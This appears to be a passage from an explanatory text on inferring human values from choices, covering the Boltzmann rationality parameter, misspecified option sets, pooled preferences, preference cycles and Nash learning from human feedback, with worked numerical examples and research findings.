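For a single set of pairwise choices, a wrong β only rescales the scores and leaves their order unchanged. It causes worse errors when something else, such as a prior belief, fixes the size of the rewards, or when the modeller combines kinds of feedback that are not equally noisy. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied these cases in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* and noted that earlier work usually set β to 1 or to another fixed value for every kind of feedback.

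Their remedy is to calibrate β using a known reward function. They ask a person to give feedback as if this reward function were the person's own, then choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. Because the reward is known, they can estimate β separately from the score differences. They then use this β to infer unknown rewards.

Experiments in simulated grid worlds measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred values instead of the true ones. When the simulated person's choices were very noisy, the calibrated β gave much lower regret than the default of 1, and almost the same as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

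Suppose a robot considers only two possibilities, that a is worth two points more than b or two points less. If a is worth more and the person's β is 0.5, they choose a over b 73% of the time. They still have about a one in eight chance of choosing a at most twice in five choices. If they choose it exactly twice and the robot assumes the correct β, the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of b, which a few more choices can easily reverse. If the robot assumes a β of 5, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so it treats an ordinary run of mistakes as nearly conclusive evidence.

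Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β whenever the person chooses a worse option. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and the claim is not true in general. After a correct choice between two options, a reward function that doubles the true gap between them has a higher likelihood than the true one. The true reward still has a higher likelihood than its reverse, so an assumed β that is too low but positive does not favour the wrong option.

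The simulations also included people with systematic biases. Calibrating β reduced regret when people gave too little weight to the future or attended mainly to the most intense moments, but made no difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where calibration helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

The best kind of feedback also depends on β. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when the person was highly consistent, and comparisons were the most informative when the person was noisy, because a noisy person choosing among all trajectories often picks one that reveals little. In a study with seven people, calibration improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give through a slippery control interface. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample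 was very small, and calibration assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that no amount of behaviour can reveal what someone values without assumptions about how they pursue it. The paper uses the term "planner" for the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. For a Boltzmann chooser, the planner is the Boltzmann rule with a particular β. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

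Any reward function fits any behaviour if we allow a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The Boltzmann rule has a version of this problem, because β(u(a) − u(b)) stays the same if we change the sign of β and of every score. Someone who usually takes tea over coffee may like tea more and choose fairly well, or like coffee more and tend to choose the worse option. Modellers exclude the second reading by requiring β to be positive, a requirement they cannot test with pairwise choices.

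We might hope that the sensible explanation is also the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
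- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person values doing anything else, and fails perfectly.

Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify each bias and its strength. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

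The argument leaves some hope of inferring values from choices, as Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because people also err systematically. If a bias makes someone repeatedly take the worse option, applying the rule leads us to infer that they prefer it.

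One partial answer is to model particular biases. Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with short-sighted planning and a tendency to discount the near future too steeply. Another is to start with a planner close to the Boltzmann rule and let it adapt to the person's behaviour. Both limit which planners are possible, as the argument requires. A more ambitious proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower in the environments where people evolved, which would give independent evidence about the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

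Calibration also adds information, because it fixes the reward and leaves only the planner to infer. If a person told to prefer tea usually picks tea, a negative β explains their choices in the test poorly. But someone could follow the instruction well and still choose badly for themselves, so applying the result to their own values is still an assumption.

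## What does the inference return when the model is wrong?

Maximum likelihood returns scores for almost any set of choices, including choices that don't fit the Boltzmann model. How misleading the scores are depends on why the choices don't fit.

### One set of scores for many people

Suppose 60% of a group prefer x to y by a score gap of 3, and the other 40% prefer y to x by a gap of 5. Everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The pooled probability of choosing x is then

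0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.0067 = 0.574

A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled choices puts x above y by 0.30. But the average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, which favours y. The signs differ because pooling averages probabilities, which cannot fall below 0 however strong the preference. If the minority preferred y by 500 points instead of 5, the pooled probability would fall only from 57.4% to 57.2%.

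In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer ones a lot.

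If people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda score, whatever process produced the choices. This follows because the fitted scores reproduce the total number of times people chose each option. If a has a higher fitted score than b, the model predicts that a does better than b against every third option and beats b more than half the time. So a has a higher predicted total than b, and therefore a higher observed total.

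When people choose without noise, each person's contribution to an option's Borda score is the share of the other options that person ranks below it. This limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which can be an advantage, but it also hides how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it.

The fit can go wrong even when most people prefer the option with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which people always choose what they value most:

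| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Most people choose a over b, a over c, and b over c, which is also the order of the average values. But the fit puts b first, because b beats c by 90% to 10% while a beats c by only 60% to 40%. If nobody had compared anything with c, the fit would have put a above b. The 60% who like a best could also move a into first place by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's Borda score to 35%.

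The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected. Take the cyclic chooser, who picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores are all equal. If the choice between a and b comes up ten times as often as each of the others, a ranks first, c second and b third. If the choice between b and c comes up ten times as often instead, b ranks first.

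The simplest remedy is to record who gave each answer. With enough repeated answers, a developer could fit separate scores for the two groups in the first example and average them, which gives the correct gap of −0.2. This still assumes that everyone has the same β. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover even the order of the average values without knowing who answered. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the group and −1 to the rest. Choices split evenly, as they would if b were worth 1 to half the group and −3 to the rest, but the average value of b is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

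They propose detecting the disagreement instead, by training a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. They tested this on a dataset where people judged which chatbot response was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. The reward model received no information about which criterion people had used. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses.

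The ordinary model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution reduced this to 13% in one version of the method and 20% in another, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. Without this scoring rule, the two versions preferred the harmful response 32% and 31% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from penalising responses with uncertain scores, which the developers had to choose to do.

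### Errors that do not average out

Suppose someone likes coffee more than tea by 0.5 points, but the menu always lists tea first, which adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing tea. They choose tea 62% of the time, so the inference returns a preference for tea of 0.5 points. The standard error is 0.21 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000, so more data make the wrong answer look more certain.

Random carelessness distorts the inference much less. If the menu has no effect but the person chooses by coin toss one time in five, the inferred preference for coffee shrinks from 0.5 to 0.40 and keeps the right sign.

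An experimenter who suspects that menu order affects the choice can present both orders and average the two log-odds, as with order effects in language models. This only works for influences the experimenter knows about and can vary. It also assumes that the influence doesn't reflect what the person values. That assumption is safe for menu order but less so for loss aversion, since someone who minds a loss more than an equal gain may be making a mistake or may simply care more about losses.

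In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that noise alone cannot account for such patterns, and that a list of known biases will always be incomplete. They favour treating errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. On this view, a choice made after long deliberation is better evidence of what someone values than a quick one, and a failed plan can still show what the person was trying to do. With this approach, the modeller can predict which errors are likely, but still has to model what the person finds difficult.

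A bias can also affect which options a person considers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) simulates a person who shows a robot a route across a grid containing lava. From this route, the robot infers how much the person minds lava and how much they mind taking longer. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, but the robot assumes that they also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrates a long route through some lava, the robot concludes that they rejected the lava-free route. Using the reward it inferred, the robot chooses a route 0.67 points worse than the one it would have chosen had it known which routes the person considered.

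### Wrong or crowded option sets

Freedman and colleagues also describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging is all the shopper notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf. An observer who assumes that the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The Boltzmann rule shows how large this error can be. If the shopper saw only the expensive packet, they were certain to buy it whatever they value, so the purchase gives no information about their preferences. Suppose the observer assumes that the shopper saw both packets, sets β to 1, and considers it equally likely that the shopper prefers either one by two points. One purchase of the expensive packet then gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that the shopper prefers it, and three purchases give odds of about 400 to 1.

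To measure the effect more generally, Freedman and colleagues drew random pairs of option sets, one that the simulated person chose from and one that the robot assumed the person chose from. Regret is how much less reward the robot got than it would have by assuming the correct set. Each row of the table covers 24 simulations, and the "best route" is the best one in either set.

| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
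|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake usually did not change how well it performed. The average was also close to zero in the first three rows. It was high in the last row because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. In one case, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long routes.

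Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and if swapping the person's set with the robot's gives an equally likely pair. Every harmful mistake then has a matching helpful one. But the result concerns random mistakes, so it doesn't apply to a designer who always overlooks the same limitation in the same people.

They suggest assuming a large option set, because it makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But a large set can distort the inferred scores if many of the options are nearly identical. Suppose a driver takes the motorway half the time and one of ten almost identical back-street routes the other half, and doesn't care which back street. A Boltzmann model that treats all 11 routes as separate options can reproduce this only if the motorway scores ln 10 = 2.30 points more than each back street.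 With 100 back-street routes, the inferred gap would be 4.61. This is the red-bus, blue-bus problem in reverse, and grouping similar routes before fitting reduces it.

The problem is hardest to avoid when the data are demonstrations. For a language model, these are responses written by people who could in principle have written any other text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the need to know the full menu as a limitation of inferring rewards this way. Comparisons avoid this problem, but the fitted order can still depend on which other responses are in the data, as it did with c above.

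### Preferences that form a cycle

The cyclic chooser's options get equal scores, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Ranking the options anyway helps little, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities and so predicts at most 56% of individual answers correctly on average. A model with a separate probability for each pair predicts 67% correctly.

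Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that whether such cycles appear depends partly on how much detail a reward model's representation of the responses contains. If two responses look identical to the model, it must give them the same score, and disagreements about them average out. A more detailed representation separates them and can expose a cycle that no scores fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total misfit was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If each richer representation contains the poorer one, adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable misfit, because the reward model could ignore the extra features. The increase in misfit beyond the intermediate level must then come from how the models were trained or from limited data.

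Another option is to train a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, instead of scoring each one separately. It can represent any cycle, but comparing 100 responses with each other takes 4,950 predictions instead of 100 scores. The General Preference Model (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids these extra predictions by giving each response a vector and calculating the log-odds from pairs of vectors. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds between two responses are the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

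No fourth point on the circle can beat all three, because its log-odds against them always add up to zero. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to the vectors:

L(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic term

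This resembles the split of log-odds into score gaps and a cyclic remainder, except that a neural network learns both parts and can apply them to new responses. A response with a high enough r beats every member of any cycle.

They tested the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find correct responses among several candidates. The table shows average accuracy, with the better of two vector sizes for the last two rows:

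| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors only | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score and vectors | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains over Bradley-Terry are 1.7 and 0.9 percentage points. Removing individual components of the combined model changed its accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so design differences can produce changes of a similar size. The benchmark also mostly tests whether a model recognises good answers, which it can do without representing cycles. The combined model did learn an artificial dataset with a cycle and a dominant response faster and more accurately than vectors alone, but Huang and colleagues had built the dataset to contain both features.

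Training also did not fully separate the scores from the cyclic term. The cyclic term contains no hidden score only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). We therefore can't use the size of the cyclic term to measure how intransitive people's preferences are.

Using the model to train a chatbot gave larger gains. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a GPT model as judge, the resulting chatbot won 46.8% of comparisons, while one trained with Bradley-Terry scores won 40.9%. Part of this difference may come from a change in the training method, which first gave more weight to the scores and then gradually more to the cyclic term.

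A developer with a model of pairwise preferences still needs to decide what the chatbot should aim for. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each of which wants people to prefer its responses. The solution is a distribution π over responses that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

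Against the cyclic chooser, π gives each option a probability of one third and wins half the time against any opponent. Always choosing the same option would lose two thirds of the time to one of the others. In the example with three groups of people, π always chooses a, which wins a majority against each of b and c, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit favoured b. But Nash learning would still choose x in the first example, because it too uses pooled probabilities and ignores how strongly the minority feels.

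*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) compares Nash learning with reward learning when both penalise moving away from the original language model. If the game's payoffs are log-odds that add, the two methods give the same result. Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning prepares for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a chatbot. In their alternative, the system repeatedly replaces its current response with a new one, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. When the cyclic part is small, this process and Nash learning give nearly the same result. The first step in each is approximately ordinary reward learning, and the second includes most of the correction for cycles.

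With all these methods, the developer no longer has a single quantity to maximise. In a cycle, a response is good or bad only relative to the alternatives, so no single number can measure its value or be weighed against its cost. The Nash solution may give different people different answers to the same question, and adding a new response can change how often the system gives the old ones. The combined model of Huang and colleagues still includes a score, but a developer who maximises only that score ignores the cycles again.

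### When the right order is enough

If a Bradley-Terry fit puts the scores in the right order, incorrect probabilities do not matter when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit correctly ranks options by average value if each option's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution. Apart from a mild technical condition, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, so the result covers Thurstone's Case V as well as the Boltzmann rule. Of two options, the one with the higher average beats any given third option more often, so it has a higher Borda score.

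Strong stochastic transitivity implies that if most people choose a over b, a does at least as well as b against every other option. So with equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted order matches the majority order, even if the log-odds are far from additive. Moderate stochastic transitivity does not guarantee this match. The example with three groups satisfies it, with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 60%, but the fit still puts b above a.

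The inference can recover the majority order correctly and still get the order of value wrong. With only two options, strong stochastic transitivity can't be violated, but the majority chose x when the average favoured y. The tea drinker's choices are also perfectly consistent, but the order inferred from them is wrong because of the menu.

The right order is enough to pick a winner from a list, but many uses of a reward model also depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. These include weighing risks, adding up scores from different people, and training a language model with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

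### Values without a common scale

Under the Boltzmann rule, a 50% choice probability means that the two options have equal value. Tan and colleagues object that people sometimes have no preference between two options even though they don't value them equally. They call this a preferential gap. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good.

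A small improvement can distinguish a gap from equality. Suppose the person would choose each country half the time, and would choose staying with an extra $1,000 over staying without it 99% of the time. If the two countries have equal scores, the person should also choose staying with the $1,000 over moving 99% of the time. Someone with a preferential gap would probably still hesitate, as the child did between the pony and the bicycle with a bell. An AI system that treated the even split as equality would infer that $1,000 was enough to settle the choice.

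This hesitation violates additivity, but it doesn't prove that the options are incommensurable. Someone with a definite ranking who finds the comparison difficult would behave the same way. The difference matters for what a system should do, because more time or information could help with a difficult comparison, but if the values have no common scale, there may be no correct answer.

Tan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers per option. If staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving scores 2 and 9, the two options are unranked because each is better on one value. Raising the security of staying to 3 improves that option but still leaves it unranked against moving. A system that uses this representation can tell the person that the choice is hard instead of making it for them, but it gives less guidance because it leaves many pairs unranked.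 Tan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but reject them as a general account of what a person values.
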